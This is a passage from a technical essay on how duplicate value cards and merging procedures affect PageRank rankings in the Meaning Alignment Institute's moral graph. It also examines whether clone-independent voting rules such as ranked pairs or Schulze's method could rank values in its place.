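The first problem might go away if PageRank stopped dividing a node's score among its outgoing edges. In Katz centrality, an older measure, each node passes the full share of its score along every edge. Was and Skibski suggest that dividing suits processes that follow one connection at a time, like a person browsing the web, while copying suits those that spread along all connections at once, like a virus. Wisdom judgments look more like the second kind, since someone who judges both copies of A wiser than a lower value fully endorses each copy.

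Under Katz centrality, both copies of A in the second version would keep the full 4.40, and one would beat B if something broke the tie between the copies. But if the four edges were split two and two, each copy would still score only 2.70. Katz centrality would not improve the other two versions, because the favored copy in the third would reach 8.14 instead of 4.995 and B would still win the fourth with 5.25.

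### What software does with the top nodes

A and B have no outgoing edges, so in these calculations they don't pass their scores to any node. Standard software such as NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing graphs, treats such nodes differently. By default, its *pagerank* function uses the same $a$ of 0.85 and equal baseline weights, but it links every node without outgoing edges to all the nodes in the graph and scales the scores to add up to 1.

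Neither step changes the order. Gleich (2014), in *PageRank beyond the Web*, proves that sending this leftover score to all nodes in proportion to their baseline weights multiplies every score by the same number. This has the same effect as raising all the baselines by one common factor, and PageRank scores rise in proportion when all the baselines do. In the original graph the scores add up to 14.95, so the software would report about 0.294 for A and 0.237 for B, the same ratio as 4.40 to 3.55.

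The proof requires the leftover score to follow the same distribution as the baselines. If the baselines differ but the leftover score is split equally among the nodes, the order can change. NetworkX avoids this by default because it distributes the leftover score in proportion to the baselines.

### Node Redirect

Was and Skibski's paper helps explain why duplicates have these effects. They prove that PageRank is the only measure that satisfies all six of their axioms. One of these, Node Redirect, describes what happens when two nodes merge.

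The axiom applies to out-twins, which are two nodes with identical outgoing edges. Their incoming edges may differ. To merge $u$ into its out-twin $w$, delete $u$ together with its outgoing edges, move its incoming edges to $w$, and add the baseline weight of $u$ to that of $w$. Writing the new scores and weights with a prime, the axiom requires that

$$PR'(w) = PR(u) + PR(w) \quad \text{and} \quad PR'(v) = PR(v) \text{ for every other node } v,$$

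$$\text{where } b'(w) = b(u) + b(w)$$

Was and Skibski prove that PageRank has this property using a random walk. The walk starts at a node chosen with probability proportional to its baseline weight. At each step, it follows a random outgoing edge with probability $a$ and otherwise stops. It also stops at any node without outgoing edges. A node's PageRank score is the expected number of visits to it, multiplied by the sum of all baseline weights.

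Now suppose an observer can't tell $u$ and $w$ apart. The chance that the walk starts at one of them is the sum of their separate chances, and so is the chance that it enters one of them from any other node. Its next step doesn't depend on which of the two it is at, because they have the same outgoing edges. To this observer, the walk looks exactly like a walk on the merged graph. The merged node therefore gets the combined visits of $u$ and $w$, and visits to every other node stay the same.

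Clones with no edge between them are always out-twins, so the axiom applies to the second and fourth versions of the example. Out-twins need not be clones, though. A and B are out-twins because neither has any outgoing edges, but different values point to them. A shared set of outgoing edges therefore doesn't show that two cards mean the same thing.

In the second version, the two copies of A score 2.70 each. By Node Redirect, merging them gives one node with a score of 5.40 and a baseline weight of 2, while B stays at 3.55. The combined score is higher than B's, but the ranking compares each copy with B separately. Both copies could rank above B only if their scores added up to more than 7.10. Changing $a$ can't remove this problem, since PageRank satisfies Node Redirect for every value of $a$.

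Was and Skibski present the axiom as protection against the simple trick of making several copies of a web page. Merging the copies would not change their total PageRank or affect other pages. A site owner may care about that total, because visitors to any copy reach the same content. The total is less useful in a moral graph, where developers look up a single winning card for each context.

The protection also assumes that the copies divide the original's baseline weight among them. In the fourth version, each of the three copies of C instead starts with a full weight of 1. Merging them as the axiom prescribes gives one node with a baseline weight and score of 3. That node passes 2.55 to B, as much as the three copies did together, so B still has 5.25 and wins. If the merged node starts with a weight of 1, like every other node, B falls back to 3.55 and A wins.

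Deduplication therefore corrects the fourth version only by breaking the axiom's condition. Resetting the merged node's baseline to 1 removes the extra weight that the duplicates brought in, and this changes the score of every value that the merged node leads to. That is the right outcome if the three cards really were one value, but a mistaken merge takes weight away from the values above it in the same way. (Baselines could also depend on how many holders a card has, which would change what a merge should add or discard.)

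The second version is less sensitive to this choice. A single A scores 5.40 with a baseline of 2 and 4.40 with a baseline of 1, and it ranks above B in both cases.

A ranking without baseline weights would avoid this difficulty. Altman and Tennenholtz studied a simplified form of PageRank without them in 2005, and under one of their axioms, merging out-twins leaves the ranking of all other nodes unchanged, with no condition on weights. But Was and Skibski point out that this simplified measure is defined only for graphs in which every node can reach every other. A moral graph is supposed to lead from less wise values to wiser ones without leading back. In a graph with no cycles, baseline weights are the only source of score, so every value would score zero without them.

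Researchers who rank academic journals by citations have also had to deal with splitting. Was and Skibski describe a method that divides a journal's score by the number of articles it has published. If a journal splits into two identical halves, each half has half the citations and half the articles, so both keep the original's rating. PageRank has no such divisor, which is why each copy of A falls so far below the original.

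### Merging after people have voted

Participants in the 2024 trial judged only canonical cards, so a card that the software recognized as a duplicate never got edges of its own. How two nodes are merged matters more when someone notices the duplicate after both have edges.

One of these details is how the merge treats values that pointed to both copies. The lower value sends a third of its outgoing score to each copy of A and a third to X. If the merge moves edges as Node Redirect prescribes, this value has two parallel edges to A and one to X, so X still gets only a third. If the merged graph keeps at most one edge between any two values, X gets half, as it did before A had a duplicate. So undoing the effect of a duplicate requires departing from the axiom in a second way, by collapsing parallel edges.

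The merge also has to delete any edge between the two copies, which could otherwise become a loop from A to itself. In the third version, one copy points to the other, which points nowhere, so they are not out-twins and Node Redirect doesn't cover merging them. *The Power of Local Information in PageRank* (2016) includes the result that adding a loop to a node without outgoing edges multiplies its score by $1/(1-a)$, or about 6.7 when $a$ is 0.85. A's score would rise from 4.40 to about 29.3, because A would keep passing most of its score back to itself.

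### Edge Multiplication

Besides Node Redirect, which deals with duplicate nodes, Was and Skibski have an axiom for duplicate edges called Edge Multiplication. Under this axiom, replacing each of a node's outgoing edges with the same number of copies changes no score in the graph. Scores depend on how a node's outgoing edges are divided among their targets, not on how many there are.

This is a sensible defense on the web, since links are easy to create and a page shouldn't gain influence by repeating all of its links a thousand times. Was and Skibski show that it makes less sense in tennis. Several researchers have ranked players by applying PageRank to a graph in which each match is an edge from the loser to the winner. Multiplying all of the top-ranked player's defeats by 1,000 doesn't change the scores, so the player who now loses most often is still ranked as the best in history.

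Kucharczuk, Was and Skibski (2021), in *PageRank for Edges*, give a similar example for a version of PageRank that scores edges instead of nodes. If all flights from one airport go to a single destination, adding more flights on that route doesn't change the score of any connection. That would be a serious error in a model of how a virus spreads, because more flights carry more infected passengers, so they conclude that this version of PageRank is unsuitable for such a model.

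An edge in a moral graph points from the less wise value to the wiser one, like a link from the loser of a tennis match to the winner. If C's only outgoing edge goes to B, C passes 85% of its score to B whether 8 of 15 participants agreed that B is wiser, all 15 did, or 1,500 people did. This limits how much influence a campaign can gain for B by flooding a single comparison with votes. But each vote takes more effort to produce than a web link, because a person has to read a story and two cards before answering. It seems wrong to ignore how many people agreed.

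Converting a majority vote into a single unweighted edge before PageRank runs discards the size of the majority, the number of people who voted, and how many of them were unsure. It also creates a sharp threshold. If 8 of 15 participants say yes, B gains 0.85 from C, but if one of those 8 changes their mind, B gains nothing.

Developers could keep some of the information by giving each edge a weight, such as its number of yes votes. As Gleich explains, a node's outgoing score is usually divided in proportion to these weights. Suppose C has an edge to A with 8 yes votes and an edge to B with 15. C sends 0.425 to each without weights, but about 0.30 to A and 0.55 to B with them, which better reflects how people voted. NetworkX supports weights but gives every edge a weight of 1 if the data include none.

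Weights make no difference, however, when a value has only one outgoing edge, because that edge receives the whole share whatever its weight. Many values in the 2024 graph probably have only one outgoing edge or none.

For the same reason, weighting edges can't fix the fourth version of the example. Suppose 15 participants consider the step from C to B and 9 say yes, which produces one edge. If C has a duplicate, the same people might be split between two stories, with 5 of 8 saying yes to one and 4 of 7 to the other. Both are majorities, so B now has two edges from the same number of participants. Weighting the edges 5 and 4 would change nothing, because each copy of C has only one outgoing edge and so passes the full 0.85 to B.

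If instead 6 of 8 said yes to one story and 3 of 7 to the other, only one copy of C would have an edge to B. The Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 rule considered only pairs with enough votes, so dividing the participants could leave both comparisons with too few votes and B with no edge from either copy. A duplicate of C can therefore double B's support from those 15 people, leave it unchanged or remove it, depending on which story each of them reads.

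## When two value cards count as the same

The examples so far specified which nodes were copies of each other. In a real trial, software has to work this out from the text of the cards, and the answer depends on what "the same value" means.

### Three kinds of sameness

One standard is similar wording. Software usually measures it with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from a text. Texts with similar content get similar lists, so the distance between two lists roughly indicates how much the texts differ.

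By another standard, two cards express the same value if each holder would accept the other's card as a full statement of what they care about. Software could also count two cards as the same if they are clones, meaning that people treat them alike in comparisons with other values.

Any two of these standards can give different results. One participant accepted the "Religious Adherence" card "only with fellow Christians". Someone else could receive a card with the same text and want ChatGPT to help Muslims and Buddhists follow their religions too. The distance between the two cards would be zero, even though their holders disagree about whom ChatGPT should help in this way.

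Similar wording doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. If the card had included the restriction to Christians, it would have differed from the unrestricted version by a few words, and the embeddings would probably have been close. Participants might still judge the unrestricted card wiser than some third value and the restricted card less wise than that value, which would give the two cards different edges.

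Holders can also see a difference that doesn't affect anyone's judgments. Klingefjord and colleagues print three cards that people might all describe as honesty:

- "Epistemic Humility" is about doubts over one's own claims, the boundary between fact and speculation, and evidence against one's beliefs.
- "Honest Exchange" is about precise phrasing, full detail, and openings for the other person to share what they know.
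- "Embodied Authenticity" is about bodily sensations that show whether one really endorses what one is saying.

Someone who holds "Epistemic Humility" is unlikely to accept "Honest Exchange" as a full statement of what they care about. But when a user asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used, participants could judge both cards wiser than simply listing facts and less wise than some more comprehensive value. If the two cards also matched in all other comparisons, they would be clones in that context.

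Psychologists have a similar problem with questionnaires. In a jingle fallacy, scales that measure different things share a name, and in a jangle fallacy, scales that measure the same thing have different names. *semanticfa* (2026), a software package for analyzing questionnaires, screens for both by comparing how similar two scales' names are with how similar their questions are. Three cards titled "Honesty" would be a jingle, while "Igniting Curiosity" and "Following the Child's Interests" are a jangle.

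For the ranking, equal treatment matters most, because it determines how two nodes share support. But software that merges cards before participants compare them can't observe it. The holders' view matters for legitimacy, and Klingefjord and colleagues want it to be easy to verify which group of people shares a value. In practice, software uses the wording to predict what the holders would say.

### How the 2024 trial merged cards

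An appendix to the 2024 paper sets out the procedure:

1. The pool of canonical cards starts empty.
2. After each interview, a language model writes a custom card but does not immediately show it to the participant.
3. Software computes an embedding of the card's attentional policies, leaving out the title and summary, and retrieves nearby canonical cards.
4. A language model checks whether any of them could be the same value, using four criteria.
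5. If it finds a match, the participant sees the canonical card and immediately answers how well it represents what they care about.
6. If it finds no match, the custom card joins the pool.

Leaving out the titles reduces the risk of both jingles (different values that share a title) and jangles (the same value under different titles). A second check with a language model also makes sense. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues, 2026) points out that embedding models learn to measure similarity, which doesn't imply equivalence. These models also process each text separately, so they can miss differences that appear only when someone reads the two together. A language model can catch some of those differences, but it can't find a duplicate that the embedding search failed to retrieve, because it never receives that pair.

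The paper doesn't give the distance that counts as nearby. It also doesn't explain what happens if a participant rejects the canonical card.

The trial must have merged many cards, since about 485 of the 500 participants ended up with a card but the graph had only 85 values. If those 85 include every canonical card, roughly 400 people received a card that came from someone else. The printed interview may show one such case. A line on the "Religious Adherence" card mentions feelings of loyalty and blessing, which the participant had never brought up. Either the model made the line up or it came from an earlier participant.

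Some of these matches may reflect the model's writing habits more than people's values. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang et al., 2026) compared human essays on public debates with essays by five language models. Within a debate, 65.3% of the humans' main arguments had no close match among the other humans' arguments, compared with 3.4% for the models. Those models weren't summarizing interviews, so the numbers don't carry over directly. But even when the researchers supplied a human writer's main argument, biography and tone, the models' supporting arguments became only somewhat more varied. If GPT-4 has similar habits, two people who said different things could get nearly identical cards. Comparing the cards would not reveal the mistake, because the cards would leave out what the two people said differently.

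### Testing the four criteria

By the strictest criterion, two cards count as the same if someone following one card's policies would pay attention to "exactly the same things" as someone following the other's. This fits the definition of a value as a set of attentional policies. The criterion is also transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C), so using it alone would produce the same groups whatever order the cards were merged in.

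Taken literally, though, this criterion would merge very few cards. A card that matched "Igniting Curiosity" except for one missing line would count as a different value. Yet about 400 people shared somebody else's card, so either the model wrote many equivalent cards or it applied the word "exactly" loosely.

*Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, an August 2023 design post from the Meaning Alignment Institute, had a looser standard, under which two differently worded values could count as identical if they would lead to the same choices in the same situation. But people can make the same choice for different reasons. One parent might end the nightly argument about homework because the child is exhausted, and another because the arguments are hurting the family. The 2023 standard could merge these two values, which the 2024 criterion keeps apart. A developer who cares only about a model's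 behavior might prefer the looser standard, but it's difficult to check, because two values that lead to the same choice about homework may lead to different choices about bedtime.

Another 2024 criterion is that a person who articulated one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about. This needs to hold in both directions. Suppose one card has three policies and another has the same three plus a fourth. The holder of the shorter card may be happy with the longer one, but the holder of the longer card would miss the fourth policy. Under the procedure, only the newcomer is asked, so the holder of the longer card gets no chance to object if that card arrived first.

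Software can test both directions. One measure that Wullschleger and colleagues recommend uses a model to estimate the probability that text $a$ implies text $b$, and then the probability that $b$ implies $a$. It combines the two as

$$\hat{P}(a \equiv b) = \sqrt{\hat{P}(a \Rightarrow b) \cdot \hat{P}(b \Rightarrow a)}$$

If the longer card implies the shorter with probability 0.9, but the shorter implies the longer with probability 0.4, the score is 0.6. This score was tested on medical annotations, so it might work less well on value cards.

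Another criterion requires the two cards to have roughly the same level of detail. This prevents a vague card about honesty from being merged with "Epistemic Humility", but it depends more on how a card is written than on what a person values. A talkative participant might get a card with five policies and a terse participant a card with three, and the cards would then stay separate even if the value was the same. This is probably rare. The same process produces all the cards, so the Meaning Alignment Institute expected them to have about the same granularity.

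The remaining criterion covers cards whose policies differ. It requires that their holders would acknowledge the difference as "an oversight or mistake" and agree that both cards should change to the same list. This seems to contradict the demand for exactly the same attention, unless that demand applies to the cards as their holders would correct them. But the procedure keeps the older card unchanged instead of correcting it, and drops the newer card along with anything the older one had left out.

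### What the 95% figure shows

After the process, Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants about the merges, and 95% felt that their merged card represented them well. The researchers believe they can raise this to 99%, for example by using participants' approvals to adjust the embeddings.

The result is decent evidence against gross errors. If the software had often given people unrelated values, more than 5% would presumably have objected. But it doesn't show that the merged cards were duplicates. Participants saw the canonical wording first, without the card that the model had written from their own interview, so they couldn't compare the two. After a long conversation with a chatbot, many people might accept a card that is only nearly right. A card can also represent someone well without fully capturing what they care about.

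It would help to know what share of participants would have accepted a near miss, such as the closest canonical card that the model had classified as a different value. If 90% would have, then 95% is only slightly better. A better test would show each participant their custom card, the canonical card and a near miss, unlabeled and in random order, and ask which ones fully capture their value.

The figure also leaves out missed merges, because two participants with duplicate cards each see a card that suits them and have no reason to complain. A procedure that never merged anything could score close to 100%, so tuning the system only to raise this number could fill the graph with duplicates.

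An average can also hide concentrated errors. If about 400 people received someone else's card and 5% had a complaint, that is about 20 people. Their complaints would matter little for the ranking if they were unrelated, but if all 20 had the same complaint, the graph might be missing a value.

### Arrival order

Suppose each card's position is a single number, and software merges a new card into a canonical card if the two are at most 0.5 apart. Three cards lie at 0, 0.4 and 0.8.

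If the card at 0.4 arrives first, the other two are each 0.4 away from it, so both merge into it and the graph has one node. If the card at 0 arrives first and the card at 0.4 second, the second merges into the first and never enters the pool of canonical cards. The card at 0.8 is then compared only with the card at 0, which is too far away, so it becomes a second node.

Any order that starts with an end card gives two nodes. Of the six possible orders, two give one node and four give two.

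If these cards are three versions of A in the A/B graph, the order in which three people took the survey can decide the winner, even if everyone's values and judgments stay the same. A beats B as a single node, but if its support is split equally between two nodes, both lose unless an edge connects them.

In the real procedure a language model makes the final decision, but its answers can have the same weakness. Kim and colleagues had a model label the overlap between pairs of supporting arguments. When it labeled A and B equivalent, and B and C equivalent, it labeled A and C equivalent only 67.3% of the time. The remaining A and C pairs were still related, so the mismatches came mostly from small differences adding up.

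Order also determines the wording, because the older of two matching cards is kept. Early participants therefore supply the text that later participants judge and that developers may use in training.

Merging all the cards at once, after the interviews, would remove the effect of order. Kim and colleagues do something like this by grouping arguments linked by a chain of matches. Their method would always merge the three cards above into one node. But it would also merge eleven cards spaced 0.4 apart, although the outermost cards are 4.0 apart, eight times the merging distance. A stricter method would require every pair within a node to match. In the three-card example, the card at 0.4 could then join either end card but not both, and the choice would be arbitrary.

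Waiting until the end would also require a second session, because participants in the 2024 trial judged stories about other people's cards right after their own interview.

### Wrong merges

Duplicates that aren't merged stay in the graph and affect PageRank as described earlier. Merging cards that express different values can create a winner that nobody supported as a whole.

If the A/B graph also contains a distinct value E, with edges from two further values that point nowhere else, A scores 4.40, B scores 3.55 and E scores 2.70. If software merges B and E, the merged node has five incoming edges and scores 1 + 5 × 0.85 = 5.25, so it beats A. Even if E had only one incoming edge, the merged node would tie with A. The winning card has the wording of whichever of B and E came first, although the people who judged B wiser may not have agreed with E.

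This calculation assumes that B and E both had edges before the merge. That could happen under the 2023 design, in which the Meaning Alignment Institute planned to keep merging values in the background during the process. If software instead merges E into B on arrival, nobody judges E. B might keep its score of 3.55 and A would still win, but E could not win in any context, however wise people might have found it.

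### How well language models detect duplicates

No published test of this kind seems to use values cards, but researchers have recently measured language models on similar tasks. The models do best when sameness has a clear test. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five annotators judged whether swapping two wordings of a benchmark question would change the desired answer. Their judgments on 1,072 pairs matched an automatic check between 96.9% and 98.0% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The researchers were validating wordings that the check had let through, so these figures are probably better evidence about wrong matches than about missed ones.

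Agreement is lower when the texts are longer or depend on context. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for verifying claims in peer reviews, used GPT-5-mini to decide whether two claims expressed the same proposition. An annotator who couldn't see its verdicts agreed with them on 89.3% of 150 pairs. Agreement ranged from 84% to 94% depending on which model had extracted the claims, and was lowest for a model whose claims were often long or hard to interpret on their own.

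Opinions are harder to compare, even for people. Kim and colleagues sorted pairs of main arguments into four categories: equivalent, strong overlap, weak overlap and different. On 100 pairs, Gemini 3 Flash chose the same category as one human annotator 69% of the time and as the other 63%. The two annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. When the researchers reduced the categories to two, substantial overlap or not, the model agreed with each annotator on 93% of pairs, and the annotators agreed with each other on 90%.

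So a good model is about as reliable as a second person. But deduplication has to draw roughly the line between equivalence and strong overlap, and people often disagree about where that line is, which a more capable model can't change.

An older model did much worse on a similar task. In *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of 0.441 out of 1 when sorting pairs of arguments into four levels of similarity. F1 penalizes both wrong uses of a label and missed ones. Mistral-22b, a much smaller model, reached 0.636 after training on that task, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in learning this dataset's boundaries between the levels. The 2024 trial used a GPT-4 model that is older than GPT-4.1.

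Even a low error rate can add up, because each new card may be compared with several neighbors. If a model wrongly accepts 3% of distinct neighbors and the search retrieves five of them, the chance of at least one wrong match is $1 - 0.97^5$, or about 14%, assuming the errors are independent.

The cut-off for a match may matter even more than the model. Kim and colleagues also examined the supporting arguments in human essays that shared a main argument. With the same texts and model labels, 94.9% of the supporting arguments were unique if only equivalent arguments counted as matches, but 41.0% were if strong overlap counted too.

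Psychologists haven't found a principled cut-off either. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026) describes how Wulff and Mata used embeddings to look for jingles and jangles among 459 psychological scales. Some of the results looked plausible, but the threshold for calling a pair problematic remained largely arbitrary.

### Duplicate or gain in wisdom

In many databases, a cut-off that is too strict just leaves some duplicates. Merging is a more basic problem in a moral graph, because wisdom judgments are meant to connect closely related values. GPT-4 writes its stories about such pairs, and software chooses each participant's three stories by how close they are to that person's own value in embedding space. Many of the pairs that could produce edges are therefore also the most likely to be merged, and a slightly looser cut-off would treat two values as duplicates when participants might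 have judged one wiser than the other.

In principle, the definition of wisdom distinguishes duplicate values from a gain in wisdom. Two values are duplicates if learning to choose by either one removes the need for the other. If this is true in only one direction, there is a gain in wisdom.

The merging criteria don't draw this distinction clearly. They allow two cards to merge when the holders would attribute the difference to an oversight or mistake. But Klingefjord and colleagues also describe a wiser value as one that can address "an error or omission" in another, so that people would regard the change as learning.

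Suppose one parent's card is about noticing what makes a child curious, and another's also covers noticing when the child is too tired to learn. The first parent reads the longer card and says they should have thought of that. The two cards are one value under the merging criteria, because the parent's omission was an oversight. But the parent has also learned something, so the graph should have an edge between them under the definition of wisdom.

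The choice of cut-off can change the winner. Suppose the A/B graph includes two slightly worse versions of B, each with an edge to B. A loose cut-off merges the three versions into one node, and A wins. A strict cut-off keeps them separate, so the two edges count as gains in wisdom and B wins. Perhaps B deserves some credit for those edges if the versions differ in substance, since people have then twice found it to be an improvement. But if they differ only in wording, B wins only because someone wrote two worse versions of the same value.

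Whoever sets the cut-off for merging value cards decides which differences participants get to judge. Participants could settle some of the close cases if they read two stories, one about someone moving from the first value to the second and one about the reverse. If most people accepted both stories, the cards would merge, and if they accepted only one, the graph would gain an edge. But people might accept plausible stories in both directions even when the values are only similar.

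Asking participants directly whether two cards describe the same value might work better. None of the four answers the Meaning Alignment Institute described in 2023 covered two versions of the same value. Such an answer would be easy to add, but the main drawback is that participants would use some of their few judgments on possible duplicates.

### A sensitivity test

Since no cut-off is clearly correct, it would be useful to know which winners depend on it. Researchers could rebuild the graph many times:

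1. Have a language model label every pair of original cards on a graded scale, such as the four categories above, and store the answers.
2. Shuffle the order of arrival and rerun the merging procedure, using several cut-offs for each order.
3. Repeat this with different judging models and embedding models.
4. Compute PageRank for each version and record the winner in each context.

They would report how often each original winner survives. A winner survives a run if that run's top node contains more than half of the cards that the original node stood for.

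As a small example, suppose that the four lower values point to all three versions of A, that no edges connect the versions, and that B is a single node.

| Merging distance | Nodes for A | Orders in which A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.5 | 1 or 2 | 2 of 6 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 6 of 6 |

Averaging the rows would give A a survival rate of 44% and hide how much the result depends on the cut-off. Researchers should report each setting separately.

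Changing the judging model can have an effect similar to moving the cut-off. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters as judges of whether answers meant the same thing. Their accuracy differed by 1.4% on average, but in most cases the smaller model was more conservative about treating answers as equivalent, particularly with less obvious rewordings. A similar bias would leave more duplicates in a moral graph.

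Most of the test would be cheap. If there are 485 original cards, they form 117,370 pairs. Kim and colleagues spent about $300 labeling 294,765 pairs of supporting arguments. At that rate, labeling the card pairs would cost roughly $120 per judging model, or somewhat more if the cards are longer than the arguments. Tests of new orders and cut-offs can then reuse the stored labels.

The Meaning Alignment Institute has released its code and an export of the 2023 graph, but researchers would also need the custom cards that canonical cards replaced. They can use the existing votes to test what happens when nodes merge, but not when a node splits, because nobody voted on the discarded cards. As a rough check, they could give each restored card all the edges of the old node, then repeat the test with those edges divided at random among the restored cards. If the winner stays the same under one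 assumption but changes under the other, they would need to collect new votes on the restored cards.

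## Can a clone-independent voting rule rank values instead

Duplicates can change the winner under PageRank, so one possible remedy is to rank the values with a voting rule that is independent of clones. Instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze's method all qualify when voters rank every option. But participants in a moral graph compare only two values at a time, so instant runoff can't be used.

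*Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz, 2024) proves that no procedure can reliably find an instant-runoff winner if each question covers only some of the options, no matter how many questions it asks. For example, suppose half the voters rank a > b > c and the other half rank c > b > a. Every head-to-head contest is a tie, and instant runoff eliminates b, which nobody ranks first. Now swap a and b on every ballot. Every contest is still a tie, but instant runoff eliminates a instead, so the answers to pairwise questions can't determine which option to eliminate.

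Ranked pairs and Schulze's method need only the head-to-head margins (*Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets*, 2025). Comparisons between two values are therefore the right kind of data for these methods, but both methods need many of them.

### Missing comparisons

Only 100 of the 3,570 pairs of values in the 2024 trial (2.8%) have an edge. The trial collected at most 1,500 judgments, fewer than one for every two pairs, and each judgment applies to only one context. Collecting 15 judgments on every pair in a single context would take 53,550 judgments, or 17,850 participants at three stories each.

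Researchers could compare only values from the same scenario. If each of the three scenarios had produced about 28 values, there would be 378 pairs per scenario, and 1,890 participants could cover them. But a ranking limited to one scenario would leave out values from the others that people find just as suitable. Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants a mixture of values from all three scenarios and asked which would be wise to apply in the one they had chosen. Participants picked 38.2% of the values from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from the others.

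The A/B graph shows what these rules do when comparisons are missing. Its nine values form 36 pairs, but it has only seven edges, none of them between A and B. Ranked pairs accepts all seven results, which fit a ranking with A on top as well as one with B on top. Schulze's method finds no path of victories from A to B or from B to A. If missing comparisons count as ties, both rules give the same results for all four versions of the graph:

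| Version of the graph | PageRank winner | Ranked pairs or Schulze |
|---|---|---|
| One A, one B | A | A and B tie |
| Two copies of A, all four values point to both | B | Both copies and B tie |
| The same, plus an edge from one copy of A to the other | A | The favored copy and B tie |
| One A, plus two duplicates of a value below B | B | A and B tie |

A and B are now tied, because duplicates no longer affect their order and nothing else separates them. Zavist and Tideman's version of ranked pairs would break the tie using one voter's complete ballot, but no participant has filled one in.

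A tie between A and B may be an accurate result. Klingefjord and colleagues leave unresolved conflicts, which they say occur about 4% of the time, out of their graph and accept that the model must then use its own discretion. Developers could leave the choice between A and B to the model in the same way. But in a graph as sparse as the one from 2024, many values could tie for first, which would give a model little guidance.

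### How few comparisons could be enough

If a majority judged A wiser than B in one more comparison, A would win under both rules, as long as the other missing pairs still counted as ties.

Those pairs could turn out differently if somebody asked about them. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2025) looks for necessary winners, which are options that win however the missing comparisons turn out. Several of the rules it studies need at least $m-1$ comparisons among $m$ options to guarantee a winner. With the edge between A and B, the example has exactly eight comparisons for nine values. A chain of victories leads from A to every other value, which guarantees A a place in the top cycle, the smallest group whose members all beat every option outside it. A isn't guaranteed to win under ranked pairs, because a value below A could still beat all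 the others by large margins, including B, and B's three lower values could be strong rivals too.

Establishing a winner among 85 values takes at least 84 comparisons, fewer than the trial's 100 edges, but they would have to be the right ones. The safest way is to show that one value beats each of the others head to head, since ranked pairs and Schulze's method both elect such a value, called a Condorcet winner. If 15 people judge each pair, that value needs 8 votes against each of its 84 rivals, or 672 in total. The trial may have collected twice that many judgments, but researchers can't limit themselves to the necessary questions unless they already know which value will win.

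Finding the winner takes more work. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (Dey, 2016) cites a proof that $2n - \lfloor \log_2 n \rfloor - 2$ comparisons are enough to find a Condorcet winner among $n$ options, if one exists. For 85 values, that is 162 comparisons. A knockout contest uses 84 and leaves one unbeaten value, which has won at least six comparisons. Up to 78 more then show whether it beats every other value. At 15 judgments per comparison, this would take 2,430 judgments from 810 participants in each context, which seems feasible for a project somewhat larger than the 2024 trial.

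However, there may be no Condorcet winner. Dey proves that Copeland's rule then requires comparing every pair of options in the worst case, and so does the Markov set, which scores options by a random walk, like PageRank. His paper doesn't cover ranked pairs or Schulze's method. For ranked pairs, *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners Given Partial Orders* (2014) proves that deciding from incomplete ballots whether an option must win is coNP-complete, meaning that probably no algorithm is fast in every case. This holds even if each ballot leaves at most eight pairs undecided, and each participant in the trial left more than 3,500 undecided.

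All of these counts also assume that every comparison has a winner, but judgments about wisdom often don't produce one. Participants in the trial declined to put either curiosity or family life first, and asking more people might only confirm that neither is wiser. A "no" to a story is weaker than a vote for the other value, because a participant can deny that the narrator became wiser without believing that someone moving the opposite way would have.

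Researchers could instead ask which of two values ChatGPT should follow in a given context. Most people could answer that for any pair, and their answers would provide the margins that the ranked pairs method uses. But this would amount to voting on values, which Klingefjord and colleagues designed the moral graph to avoid.

### Measuring how close two options are to being clones

Even with a full set of comparisons, clone independence would protect only against exact clones. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, studies what happens when two options are nearly clones. He uses two measures:

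$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{i : |\sigma_i(x)-\sigma_i(y)|>1\}\bigr| \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(|\sigma_i(x)-\sigma_i(y)|-1\bigr)$$

Here $n$ is the number of voters and $\sigma_i(x)$ is the position of option $x$ on voter $i$'s ballot. The first measure, $\alpha$, is the share of voters you would have to delete to make $x$ and $y$ exact clones. The second, $\beta$, is the average number of swaps between neighboring options needed per ballot to put $x$ and $y$ side by side. Both are zero for exact clones, and they are equal when there are three options.

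With more options, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can give very different results. In one of Delemazure's examples, ten voters rank 100 options. Nine voters put two options next to each other at the top, but the tenth ranks one first and the other last, so $\alpha$ is only 0.1 while $\beta$ is 9.8. Value cards could easily produce this pattern. Most people might treat the "Religious Adherence" card the same with or without its restriction to Christians, while a few rank the two versions far apart. The two versions would be close to clones by $\alpha$, but $\beta$ would show that some participants care a great deal about the difference.

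In principle, software could use such measures to look for duplicates in rankings instead of in the texts of cards. *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the difficulty depends on how a clone is defined. Groups that at least a given number of voters rank consecutively are easy to find. Finding a group of a given size that every voter ranks almost consecutively is NP-complete, and so probably slow in the worst case, although a faster algorithm exists if only a few other candidates may come between the group's members.

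Deduplication must assign every value to exactly one node, not just find one such group. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that this assignment problem is also NP-complete under both definitions once groups can have three members, but easy if they have at most two. For 85 values, these results may matter less than the missing data, since the algorithms need complete rankings.

### An impossibility with eleven voters

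Delemazure extends Tideman's requirement to approximate clones. If two options are close enough to being clones, removing one should not change the result, except that if the removed option was winning, the other may win instead. He proves that no rule that follows the majority when only two options remain can meet this requirement for any $\alpha$ above zero.

Eleven voters are enough to show the problem:

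| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | a > b > c |
| 5 | c > b > a |
| 1 | a > c > b |

Options b and c are exact clones, because all 11 voters rank them next to each other. Options a and b are almost clones, since only the last voter separates them, so $\alpha$ is 1/11, or about 0.09. Suppose a rule treats that as close enough. Whichever option it elects, removing one option leads to a contradiction:

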